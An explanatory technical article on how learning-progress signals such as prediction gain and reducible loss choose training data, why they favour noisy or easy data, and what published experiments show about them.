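# How learning-progress signals fail when they choose training data

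## What is a learning-progress signal, and how does it choose training data?

A learning-progress signal measures how much a machine-learning model seems to improve when it trains on a given piece of data. Engineers use such signals to decide what the model should train on next. The idea comes from research around 1990 on curiosity in artificial agents, which rewarded agents for experiences that improved their predictions. Engineers now apply it to language models to decide, for example, how much code to mix with web text, or which exercises a task-writing model should produce.

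True learning progress, the goal of training, is how much training on given data reduces a model's expected loss on the tasks people care about. Measuring it for every candidate example would require taking a trial training step on each one and re-testing the model every time, which would use far more compute than the training itself. A learning-progress signal is a substitute that takes less compute to measure and should rise and fall with true learning progress.

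### Loss, gradients and the scoring loop

A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct output, so a model that gives the right next word a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39, and a model that is certain of the right word has a loss of zero. The model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. The gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way downhill:

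θ′ = θ − η ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is the batch, L is the loss and η is the step size. If the step raises the probability of the right word from 0.25 to 0.30, the loss drops from about 1.386 to 1.204, so the prediction gain on that example is about 0.18.

The simplest way to train on several tasks is to sample each one equally often (uniform sampling). A scheduler is a procedure that instead uses signal values to choose the data. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), the scheduler keeps a probability for each task. It draws a task according to those probabilities, then a batch from that task, and the model takes a training step on the batch. The program computes the signal, usually by comparing losses before and after the step, and divides it by the time the batch took to process, to measure progress per unit of computing time. The scheduler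 then adjusts its probabilities and repeats the process.

Graves and colleagues distinguish two aims the loop can serve. One is a low average loss over all tasks. The other is a low loss on a single target task, in which case the other tasks matter only if they help the model learn the target. Data chosen to lower the average loss may therefore waste training when only the target task matters.

Other schedulers rank single examples. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) uses online batch selection, in which the program draws a large batch at random, scores every example in it and trains only on the few with the highest scores. Scoring an example takes a forward pass (running the model without updating it), which needs at most about a third of the computing of training on that example. Even so, scoring 320 candidates to keep 32 takes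 roughly three times as much computing as the training step that follows, though extra machines can do the scoring in parallel.

All these loops are supposed to correct themselves through feedback. A task with a high score gets more data, the model masters it, the score falls, and the scheduler shifts to other tasks. This works only if the score falls as the model masters the task.

### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

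The earliest curious agents lacked this property. Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems with two parts, a controller that chooses actions and a "world model" that predicts how the environment will respond. The controller earned reward whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. He expected that the world model would learn from its mistakes, the reward would disappear, and the controller would get "bored" and go elsewhere.

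In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) explained that this fails when part of the environment is random, because the errors there never shrink and the controller keeps getting rewarded for experiences that teach the world model nothing. He proposed rewarding improvement instead. An additional network, the confidence module, learns to predict how wrong the world model will be in each situation. After each observation both networks update, and the reward is the drop in predicted error. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then steers the agent towards action sequences that should produce more such drops. In a test world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Schmidhuber closed by recommending the principle for choosing training examples for "any kind of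 learning system".

Robotics research exposed two weaknesses in the measurement. Comparing the error just before and just after a single experience is vulnerable to chance fluctuations, so later systems average errors over a window of time. But a plain running average can also fall when a robot only switches activities. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* describes a robot that bumps into walls for a while, where its predictions are poor, and then stops and looks at the wall, where they are nearly perfect. The average error drops sharply at the switch. The robot's reward system counts this drop as progress, so the robot goes back to bumping into walls to get the reward again.

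Their remedy was to compare like with like. The system divides the space of situations and actions into regions, each with its own predictor and its own record of errors. It starts with a single region and splits any region that accumulates 250 examples, choosing the cut that makes outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, developed the method further and ran it on a physical robot. In simplified notation, the progress in region k at time t is

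LP_k(t) = ē_k(t − τ) − ē_k(t)

where ē_k is the mean of recent errors in that region and τ is the length of the look-back, typically 15 visits to the region. The robot standing at the wall now has its error compared with the last time it stood at a wall, and the false progress disappears.

In the earlier simulation, a wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, which is trivial to predict. Another made the toy stand still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove. A third made the toy move at random. The robot concentrated on the first range until its predictions stopped improving, then moved on to the harder problem of predicting its distance from the still toy. It spent little time on the random range.

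Graves and colleagues applied the idea to the training data of neural networks. People had usually designed curricula by hand, setting a score the network had to reach before moving to harder tasks, so someone had to know the order of difficulty in advance. A progress signal does not require that order, but it does require the data to be divided into regions. Oudeyer and colleagues' robots had to discover their regions, whereas training data comes already divided into labelled tasks or, in the pretraining of language models, into domains such as code and web pages. But a label like "web pages" covers material of very uneven difficulty and quality, and the signal is a single average over all of it.

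### The noisy television problem

The trap Schmidhuber described, in which a curious learner is drawn to random input it can never predict, is now called the noisy television problem. In the usual thought experiment, an agent finds a television that shows a random channel each time the agent presses a button. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze and saw learning slow drastically. They explain that if the reward is prediction error, even an agent with a perfect model of its environment has an expected reward equal to the entropy of the outcome (its average unpredictability), so it seeks out whatever has the most entropy.

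Prediction error combines two kinds of loss that the learner would have to tell apart, the loss that more data could remove and the loss that would remain. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a model starts out believing it is fair. The model's expected loss is 0.69 at first. After many tosses it learns the bias and the loss settles at about 0.33, which further tosses don't reduce. The 0.36 that went away was due to the model's ignorance of the bias. The 0.33 that remains is the irreducible loss, due to the randomness of the coin itself. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the standard names, epistemic uncertainty for the removable part and aleatoric uncertainty for the rest.

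The line between them also depends on the learner. Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information can produce the same trap without any true randomness. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that runs fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but the robot lacks the measurements to predict it, and a robot that seeks out prediction errors may keep crashing. Training data from the web contain many such traps, including images with the wrong caption and text that refers to something the model cannot see.

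Many signals approximate an ideal measure called information gain, which is how far new data shift a learner's probability distribution over possible parameter values, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated distribution from the original one. These approximations tend to bound information gain only from above. Graves and colleagues note that prediction gain is an upper bound on information gain for one class of Bayesian models, and Hou and colleagues prove a similar bound, up to a constant, for an improvement-based reward under simplifying assumptions. With such a bound, a low score guarantees that the learner gained little information, but a high score alone doesn't guarantee that it gained much. Information gain also doesn't measure usefulness, since a learner can gain a great deal of information about something nobody will ever test.

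### Schedulers as bandits

Many schedulers treat the choice of data as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates, and each pull reveals only the payout of the machine pulled. As Yuan (2022) explains in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trying all machines evenly wastes money on bad ones, while settling early on the best so far risks missing a better one. For a scheduler, each machine, or arm, is a task or domain, a pull is a training step on data from it, and the payout is the learning-progress signal.

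Two things make the training version harder than the casino. Payouts drift, because a task that was worth a lot an hour ago may be worth nothing once the model has learned it. And, as Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, stress in their comparison of 14 signals, the goal is low error across all tasks, yet the scheduler sees only a noisy and indirect score for the one it just picked. Graves and colleagues used an algorithm designed for drifting payouts, Exp3.S, which draws task k out of N with probability

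π(k) = (1 − ε) exp(w_k) / Σ_i exp(w_i) + ε/N

The weight w_k rises when task k yields a high reward. The algorithm divides each reward by the probability of having drawn that task, so that it doesn't undervalue tasks it rarely draws. It also mixes a little of every weight into the others, so that a task with a low weight can recover. The last term gives every task a minimum probability of being drawn. With 20 tasks and ε at 0.05, the value Graves and colleagues chose, that minimum is 1 in 400. They also rescaled rewards to run from −1 to 1, clipping values below the 20th and above the 80th percentile of past rewards, which limits how much a single extreme reward can change the schedule.

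Exp3 and related algorithms have mathematical guarantees about regret, the gap between the reward they collect and the reward a good fixed strategy would have collected. These guarantees cover only the reward as the signal measures it, so if the signal gives high reward to the wrong data, a better bandit algorithm will find that data sooner.

### The main signals

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) relates several signals by writing each as the current error minus a baseline. If the baseline is zero, the signal is plain prediction error. If it is the error just after one training step, the signal is prediction gain. If it is the error the model would still make at the end of training, the signal is reducible loss, the part of the current loss that training can still remove. The remaining signals in the table change either the data used to measure the loss or the stretch of training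 over which the loss is compared.

| Signal | Formula | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss level (prediction error) | L(x, θ) | The example itself | One forward pass, which training on the example does anyway |
| Prediction gain | L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′) | The same example, before and after the step | One extra forward pass |
| Self-prediction gain | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′), with x′ from the same task as x | A fresh example from the task | Two extra forward passes; noisier than prediction gain |
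| Error derivative over a window | ē_k(t − τ) − ē_k(t) | A log of past errors for each task or region | Almost no computing, but the score lags behind the model |
| Reducible loss | L(x, θ) − L(x, θ_ref) | Held-out data on which to train a reference model θ_ref | Training the reference model once, then a forward pass per candidate |
| Slope of a fitted loss curve | −dL̂_k/dn, where L̂_k(n) is the fitted loss of domain k after n units of data | The loss history of each domain | Refitting a small curve from time to time |
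| Learnability score | p(1 − p), where p is the success rate | Several attempts at each task and a way to mark them | Generating all the attempts |
| Measured gain on a held-out test | L(z, θ) − L(z, θ′), with z from the tasks one cares about | Test examples kept out of training | Two passes over the test sample for every step scored; very noisy if the sample is small |

Loss level, reducible loss and the learnability score can be computed before the model trains on an example, so they can be used to select individual examples. Prediction gain and related signals can be computed only after the training step. A scheduler can use them to choose which task to draw from next, but the model has already trained on the example that produced the score. Graves and colleagues also approximated prediction gain with the squared length of the gradient, which avoids the extra pass. They showed that prediction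 gain is biased towards tasks with highly variable gradients and that the approximation makes this bias worse.

The signal in the last row of the table directly measures what people want, which is improvement on the target task. Graves and colleagues tested it with a fresh example from that task and found it prone to high variance. A more fundamental problem is that early in training, no single batch may improve a hard target, even when the model needs practice on easier tasks. A scheduler that uses only progress on the target then can't tell which easier tasks would help.

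Mindermann and colleagues derived reducible loss by looking for an equivalent to that same held-out measurement that takes less computation. By Bayes' rule, the amount by which one example improves a model's prediction of the held-out set equals the amount by which the held-out set would improve its prediction of the example. The second quantity is easier to estimate, by training a reference model on the held-out set and checking how well it predicts each candidate. If the reference model does well where the current model does badly, the example is learnable and still unlearned. The equality holds for ideal Bayesian learners, and the practical method departs from it by using ordinary trained networks and a reference model that has seen only the held-out data. The reference model can also be small. In one experiment, a single reference model, trained for 37 times fewer steps than each target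 model, was used for all 40 random seeds of five target architectures. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) interprets the reducible-loss score as a measure of information gain.

*Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) chooses pretraining data without needing a separate reference model. While the main model trains, it fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the amount of training, to each domain. It uses this fit to estimate how much the model can still improve on the domain, and combines that estimate with a score for how much the domain contributes to the overall fall in loss. It smooths both quantities by averaging them over time.

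The learnability score suits tasks with a right or wrong answer, such as mathematics problems. It peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, drops to 0.09 at a success rate of 90 per cent, and is zero for tasks the model always or never solves. The score doesn't compare the model before and after training, so it is a guess about where progress is likely. The measured success rate is also imprecise. With eight attempts at a problem the model truly has a one-half chance of solving, the standard error is about 0.18.

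### Four failures behind a high score

A scheduler can maximise its signal and still waste most of its training steps. This can happen in four ways, and each needs its own test because fixing one may not fix another.

The scheduler may choose noisy data, typically mislabelled examples, on which the score is high but true learning progress is close to zero. The score is high either because the signal includes irreducible loss or because the loss on random data fluctuates and some of the drops look like progress.

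A learning-progress signal can also prefer easy data, where the progress is real. Loss falls quickly on easy data, so a signal that tracks the fall scores it high, while harder tasks that someone cares about more improve slowly and score low. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. Easy tasks may teach the model what it needs for a hard target task, or they may keep taking up training time without bringing it closer to that target. Subtracting irreducible loss does not help, because an easy example that the model has not yet seen has a large reducible loss.

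Data are redundant if the model has already learned what they teach, or will soon learn it from other examples. Mindermann and colleagues use the word in the first sense, for points whose training loss cannot fall further. The second kind of redundancy is harder to detect. A thousand near-copies of a new web page may all score well because each would teach the model something on its own, but once the model has trained on a few, the rest are no longer useful. Schedulers that score a whole batch before training on any of it cannot detect this redundancy. Mindermann and colleagues accept the risk, reasoning that a single gradient step changes a model's predictions very little.

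Finally, a system may reward data produced in response to the score, whereas in the other three cases the signal misjudges data that already exist. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot used a wall to arrange its own experience so that the average error kept falling while it learned nothing. The modern counterpart is a proposer, a model that writes tasks for another model, the solver, and earns reward when those tasks score highly. The problem should get worse with selection pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure favours high scores. Mild reweighting of a fixed set of domains gives little opportunity for this failure, while a proposer trained over thousands of steps to raise the score has many chances to find tasks on which the signal is wrong.

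## Does a drop in loss on an example show that the model has learned?

A drop in loss on an example does not by itself show that the model has learned. A training step changes the parameters to lower the loss on the current batch, so that loss nearly always falls, even when the batch is pure noise. Prediction gain measures progress by the whole fall. Graves and colleagues calculated how much of the fall is genuine progress, assuming that the step is small.

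### The bias in prediction gain

Let g be the gradient of the loss on an example x drawn at random from a task, and let ḡ be the average of g over the whole task. Training on x with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηg. If this step is small, the loss on any example z falls by roughly η times the dot product of g with the gradient for z. The loss on z therefore falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, rises if they point in opposite directions, and barely changes if they are at right angles.

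For prediction gain, z is x itself. The dot product of g with itself is its squared length, ‖g‖², so

E[prediction gain] ≈ η E‖g‖²

A squared length is never negative, which is why training on an example looks like progress whatever the example contains.

For true progress on the task, z ranges over all the task's examples. The gradient for z averages to ḡ, and so does g, because the draws are independent:

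true progress ≈ η ḡ·ḡ = η‖ḡ‖²

The average squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its average plus its variance, here V = E‖g − ḡ‖². Hence

E[prediction gain] ≈ true progress + ηV

Graves and colleagues omit the factor η from this last identity, although it appears in the lines leading up to it. With η restored, the bias term ηV and true progress both shrink in proportion to the step size. Their ratio stays at V/‖ḡ‖², so smaller steps won't remove the bias.

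If two tasks have equal true progress, a scheduler that maximises prediction gain will therefore choose the one whose gradients vary more. Gradients vary widely when the data are random, but also when each example teaches something different.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is its prediction of a number x, and the loss is ½(θ − x)². The parameter starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is θ − x, so the first step moves θ to 0.1x.

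Task A always gives x = 1. The loss is 0.5 before the step and ½(0.9)² = 0.405 after it, a prediction gain of 0.095. All the examples are identical, so true progress is also 0.095.

Task B gives x with mean 0 and variance 4, say +2 or −2 with equal probability. The model already guesses 0, which is the best possible guess, so there is nothing left to learn. If the draw is +2, the step moves θ to 0.2, and the loss on that example falls from 2 to ½(1.8)² = 1.62. Prediction gain is 0.38, four times the figure for A, and a draw of −2 gives the same result. But θ has moved away from the best guess, so the expected loss over the whole task rises from 2 to 2.02, and true progress is −0.02.

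For task B, the first-order formula gives a prediction gain of 0.4 and true progress of 0. These values differ slightly from the exact ones because the formula ignores the curvature of the loss.

More training doesn't correct the error. On task A, the score falls as θ approaches 1. On task B, θ fluctuates around 0 and the expected score never drops below 0.38, so a scheduler that chooses tasks by prediction gain would keep choosing B.

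### Measuring the gain somewhere else

Self-prediction gain takes the same training step but measures the loss on a fresh example from the task. The noise in the two gradients is now independent and cancels on average, so the expected score equals true progress, but individual scores vary widely. Suppose the model trains on +2 in task B. If the fresh example is also +2, the score is 0.38. If it is −2, the loss rises from 2 to ½(2.2)² = 2.42 and the score is −0.42. The average is −0.02, which is correct, but each score misses it by 0.4. A scheduler would need about 50 scores from B to place it below A by two standard errors, and a real model would change during those 50 steps. Prediction gain doesn't vary in this example, but it returns 0.38 every time when the true progress is −0.02.

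Gradient prediction gain, which scores an example by ‖g‖² alone, has the same bias and also ignores overshoot. Prediction gain accounts for overshoot because it measures the loss after the step. Suppose the loss is steeper, 10(θ − x)², with x = 1, θ again starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1. The gradient is −20, so the step moves θ to 2, and the loss is 10 both before and after. Prediction gain is therefore zero, but the gradient version predicts a drop of 0.1 × 400 = 40, four times the initial loss.

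The same algebra explains why target prediction gain, measured on a fresh example from the one task that matters, gives little signal early on if that task is hard. To first order, its expected value is η times the dot product of the average gradients for the training task and the target task, which can be close to zero early on for every available training task. The sampling noise doesn't shrink with it, so the scheduler's signal is mostly noise. Mean prediction gain, used when all tasks matter, measures the loss on an example from a randomly chosen task, and that choice adds further variance.

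Graves and colleagues also tried signals based on how much more complex the network becomes, instead of on the loss. They relied on the minimum description length principle, under which extra complexity is worthwhile only if it compresses the data by a greater amount. Complexity should therefore grow most on data from which the network can generalise. Variational complexity gain requires a network trained by variational inference, which keeps a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value and penalises the distance of those distributions from a simple reference distribution. The signal is the increase in that distance after a training step. For ordinary networks, L2 gain uses the increase in the squared length of the parameter vector. Both signals have gradient approximations that take less computation.

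### The three experiments of 2017

Graves and colleagues tested the signals on LSTMs, a type of recurrent neural network, with ten random seeds for each setting.

In the first experiment, Graves and colleagues fitted eleven statistical models, with depths from 0 to 10, to the King James Bible and generated a million characters of text from each. A deeper model bases each character on a longer stretch of preceding text, so its output is more structured and less random. The fastest way to learn the deepest source is to train on it directly, so this task doesn't need a scheduler, but the experiment shows which sources each signal selects. Training guided by L2 gain, its gradient version or the gradient version of variational complexity gain moved quickly to the deepest source. With the loss-based signals, training drifted the same way more slowly and less decisively, and at first it favoured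 the shallow sources. Graves and colleagues thought this early preference might be desirable, because simple data suit the early stages of training. The variance bias could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because the shallow sources are both the simplest and the most random.

In the second experiment, repeat copy, the network reads a sequence of random bit vectors and must output it a given number of times. Sequence length and number of repeats each range from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks, and the target was the hardest. Networks trained only on the target learned nothing. The best scheduler, which used the gradient version of variational complexity gain, concentrated first on short sequences with many repeats and then on long sequences with few. Loss also fell on many tasks the scheduler wasn't concentrating on, so the network could master all 169 without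 practising each one.

The third experiment used bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks that test simple reasoning. A network completes a task when it gets fewer than 5 per cent of the questions wrong. Graves and colleagues generated a million stories per task, enough that scores on training and test questions were indistinguishable. With prediction gain, the scheduler concentrated on "Path Finding", one of the harder tasks, until the network had solved it. It also selected the tasks that require one, two and three supporting facts in that order, without being given that order.

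The table compares each signal with uniform sampling under the same training method.

| Signal | Repeat copy | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Somewhat faster | Clearly faster, and more tasks completed |
| Self-prediction gain | Somewhat faster | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Gain on the target task (repeat copy) or on all tasks (bAbI) | Somewhat faster | Equal or worse |
| Gradient prediction gain | Much worse | Equal or worse |
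| L2 gain | Much worse | Equal or worse |
| Gradient version of L2 gain | Much worse | Equal or worse |
| Variational complexity gain | Schedule stayed close to uniform | Poor |
| Gradient version of variational complexity gain | About twice as fast | Faster at first, slightly worse later |

Target prediction gain did better on repeat copy than you would expect from the argument about hard targets. The gradient approximation did as badly as the theory predicts. For networks trained in the ordinary way, Graves and colleagues concluded that prediction gain was the most consistent signal, even though they had just shown it to be biased. They also called uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They guessed that gradients from the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its updates, so uniform sampling already contains a kind of curriculum.

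### Why a biased signal can still win

Averaging gradients over a batch removes much of the bias because it divides their variance by the number of examples. If the model in the worked example trains on 32 draws from task B at a time, B's expected prediction gain falls from 0.38 to about 0.012, while A's stays at 0.095, so A correctly ranks above B. Graves and colleagues used batches of 32 in their first two experiments and 16 in the third.

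The choice of tasks also helped. In repeat copy and bAbI, the input determines the correct output, so once the network has mastered a task, the gradient for every example is close to zero, and so is the variance. A large V therefore indicates a task the network has not yet mastered. Neither experiment included a task like B, where the variance remains after learning has finished.

If V is about the same for every task, prediction gain is too high by about the same amount on all of them, so the ranking and the scheduler's choices don't change. The lower variance of prediction gain also helps a bandit algorithm, which gets only one reading per training step from a model that keeps changing. Clipping extreme rewards limits the advantage a very noisy task can get.

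Prediction gain's success on bAbI is weak evidence that it would work on a mixture where some sources are much noisier than others, or in schedulers that score examples individually and so don't average over them.

### Replications in language understanding and speech

Glover and Hokamp (2019), in *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning*, applied the method to BERT, a pretrained language model, on eight tasks from the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. They kept the original bandit settings and ran each scheduler three times. Prediction gain scored 78.9 on average and uniform sampling 79.1. Sampling in proportion to dataset size did much worse, at 74.9, because it trained too little on the small tasks.

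Glover and Hokamp had also found in early trials that maximising prediction gain was not associated with a low average loss over the tasks. They replaced prediction gain with a reward that is zero if the loss on a task has not fallen since the last visit, and otherwise grows with the remaining loss. They then used the logs of a uniform run to compute a fixed set of sampling probabilities that should maximise this reward, and reached 80.5. The optimiser tended to put nearly all the probability on single tasks with large total rewards, so they had to add a term that kept the probabilities spread out.

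The mismatch with average loss could plausibly arise even without noise, because prediction gain measures a training step's effect only on the task that supplied the batch. Graves and colleagues concluded from their results that progress is best measured on that task alone. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) argues the opposite for reinforcement learning on several domains, noting that earlier bandit schedulers favour domains where the model is improving but are "blind to whether updates on the chosen domain benefit the others". Its scheduler adds a gradient-based measure of that benefit to the reward.

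Kuznetsova, Kumar and Tyers (2021) compared the biased and unbiased signals directly in *A Bandit Approach to Curriculum Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, training a recogniser on 27 hours of Tatar speech. They sorted the recordings into five tasks by how well the audio files compress, since noise makes a file harder to compress. With one bandit algorithm, the scheduler used up the noisier recordings first when it followed prediction gain, and moved from clean to noisy when it followed self-prediction gain. The derivation predicts this difference, although Kuznetsova and colleagues suggested that the harder recordings simply contain more information. They saw no clear pattern with the other algorithm.

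The order hardly affected accuracy. The four combinations of signal and algorithm got between 85.2 and 86.5 per cent of words wrong, against 86.0 for a curriculum set by hand, although the bandit runs needed 10 passes through the data instead of 25. A recogniser that gets more than four in five words wrong is a poor test of differences between curricula. Their formula for self-prediction gain takes the loss on the original batch before the training step and subtracts the loss on a fresh batch after it, whereas Graves and colleagues use the fresh batch both times. The result is still unbiased, but any difference in difficulty between the two batches adds noise to the score.

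A follow-up, *Curriculum optimization for low-resource speech recognition* (Kuznetsova, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), used self-prediction gain on five languages. For Chuvash, with under two hours of training audio, the share of wrong words fell from 61.4 to 41.1 per cent. For Basque, with 45 hours, the best setting only equalled the baseline of 7.5 per cent. Some settings made recognition worse. With the Tatar recordings sorted by sentence length, one scheduler raised the share of wrong words from 23.5 to 27.9 per cent. The baseline had no curriculum, so the sorting may have contributed as much to the gains as the signal did.

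### Tests on current models

*DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of prediction gain to instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns from example requests and answers. At regular intervals, the method takes a trial step on a small batch from each dataset, records the fall in loss as a fraction of the loss before the step, and undoes the step. The published formula appears to measure the fall on the same batch used for the step, which would make the score a relative prediction gain. The method averages these scores over time, multiplies the resulting weights by each dataset's original share of the collection, and guarantees every dataset a minimum sampling probability.

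They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on Tülu 2, a collection of 16 datasets, and averaged each model's scores on ten benchmarks.

| Scheduler | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 24.8 | 46.7 |
| Original proportions | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| DynamixSFT | 27.7 | 52.6 |

More than half of the advantage over uniform sampling comes from the original proportions, which the scheduler takes as given. The remaining 1.0 and 2.6 points are the better estimate of what the signal adds. Dividing by the loss also changes the bias. In the worked example, the relative gain is 0.19 for both task A and task B, so the noisy task loses its advantage, but the score still can't distinguish a task with everything to learn from one with nothing to learn. Shin and colleagues' main results don't include a version that measures the gain on a fresh batch,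 so they don't show whether removing the bias would help at this scale.

An experiment on images also casts doubt on what a falling loss indicates. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, trained an image classifier on a changing selection of images from Tiny-ImageNet. Their method combines scores for each image's current loss, the recent fall in its loss and the recent rise. They also tested each score alone. When the classifier trained on half the images at a time, its accuracy was 42.8 per cent without any of the scores, 48.0 with current loss, 48.2 with falling loss, 49.0 with rising loss and 49.1 with all three. If falling loss identified the images the classifier could learn most from, selecting for rising loss should have given lower accuracy, but accuracy was slightly higher. At the other selection ratios, the accuracies with each score alone were within half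 a percentage point of each other.

### Gains on single examples

A wrongly labelled example is a small version of task B, and researchers use this to find labelling errors. They compute each example's self-influence, which is how much training on the example changes its own loss, and inspect the examples with the highest scores. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples "significantly reduce their own loss when upweighted", while clean examples usually score low because other data support them. *f-INE* (2025) reports a test in which researchers mislabelled 20 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, then ranked the examples by self-influence to find the mislabelled ones.

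The simplest estimate of self-influence is, up to a constant, the squared length of the gradient, which is the same quantity as gradient prediction gain. Researchers who use it to measure learning progress therefore see a high score as a reason to train on an example, while those who use it to measure self-influence see a reason to check the label. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes the second view and subtracts self-influence when it estimates how much an example contributed to pretraining.

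The meaning of the score also changes during training. Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, prove that if a model has fitted its clean examples but not its noisy ones, the noisy ones have higher self-influence. Their method, which builds very small training sets, therefore favours examples with small gradients and gives most weight to measurements from early in training. On a news-classification task, a BERT model trained on the resulting set reached 86.5 per cent accuracy, against 80.9 without the scores. Using scores from only the last checkpoint gave 78.3, worse than using none. Vo and colleagues attribute this to the model having memorised the noisy examples by then, which would make their gradients small too. That is hard to reconcile with their proof, which assumes that noisy examples still have large gradients at the end of training, but the last checkpoint's scores were a poor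 guide whatever the reason.

Even when the label is right, a low training loss doesn't guarantee better performance. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) compares ways of choosing worked solutions for a student model to imitate. Training converged fastest and reached the lowest loss on the solutions to which the student already gave the highest overall probability, but the student did better on tests after training on solutions chosen by a more local likelihood score.

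A model may also lose what it gains from an example. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, in groups that were identical except for one row of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. They put a 194-token passage in that row for some models and left it unchanged for others. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given prose passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one, by 0.039 nats for one passage and 0.044 for another (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Neither difference was detectable by the end of training, but the decay is well established only for the first passage, because the final measurement for the second could not have detected a difference smaller than 0.079 nats. They also found no detectable difference in loss on held-out text. A third group saw a passage of random keyboard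 characters, which produced the largest gradient of the three. Gradient prediction gain would have scored it about 30 per cent higher than the prose.

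## Does rewarding improvement instead of error keep a learner away from noise?

The usual argument for progress signals is that they should give random text like this a low score:

1. No amount of training reduces the expected loss on pure noise below the irreducible loss.
2. Once a learner has reached that level, it makes no further progress on the noise.
3. A progress signal measures progress, so its value on the noise drops to zero.
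4. A scheduler or curious agent that follows the signal therefore moves on to data it can learn from.

The argument is sound for true learning progress, but a program must estimate progress from a limited number of errors, and on noise those errors vary widely. Suppose a learner already predicts the mean of a random number with variance 1, so its expected squared error is 1 and cannot fall. The signal compares the average squared error over the last 15 draws with the average over the 15 before them. The difference is zero on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.5. If the signal counts a change in either direction as learning, the noise scores about 0.4 on average. If it replaces negative values with zero, the noise scores about 0.2. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would require 1,600 draws in each window.

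The argument also depends on the learner converging. A learner with a fixed step size doesn't converge, because every random outcome moves its prediction a little. Its expected loss stays slightly above the irreducible loss and its parameters keep changing, so a signal that responds to those changes will keep giving the noise a positive score.

### The noisy television experiments

Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as the reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and did not see noise trap an agent in any of the games. They therefore turned to the maze with the television, which had nine rooms, and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. Without the television, agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction errors typically learned to reach it every time. The television slowed learning, but some agents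 still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training.

One of the two methods in this test should have resisted noise. It measures prediction error on features that a network learns by guessing which action the agent took between two images, so the features tend to leave out anything the agent cannot affect. But in this test the agent changes the channel, so the features are likely to include the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness as giving the agent a remote control. It also reports that rewarding a fall in prediction error was the first solution proposed to the noise problem.

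In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) considered rewarding improvement but set it aside because measuring it takes too much computing. Their agent instead learns to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. That output depends only on the input, so a predictor of the same design could in principle get every answer right. The agent earns a reward where the predictor is still wrong, mostly on unfamiliar inputs. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

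### Improvement measured on one observation

Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent moves around for 35,000 steps while a world model learns to predict the pattern in each cell. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs, and the share of late training that the agent spent there.

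| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | About 0% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Fewest previous visits | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 | 70.9% |
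| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Rewarding improvement worked much better than rewarding error, but worse than moving at random. Random movement works well here because the grid has no obstacles and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Random network distillation did well when its input was the agent's position. It failed when its input was the pixels, because every random pattern is an unfamiliar input even if its correct output is fixed.

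Bhaskara and Wang's explanation, that a reward based on one observation has high variance, accounts for only part of the problem. The reward is a form of prediction gain, so the bias from gradient variance makes its average positive on noise. Their derivation assumes that a training step brings no expected improvement on noise, which is true only for fresh observations. They also replace negative rewards with zero, which stops chance rises and falls from cancelling out.

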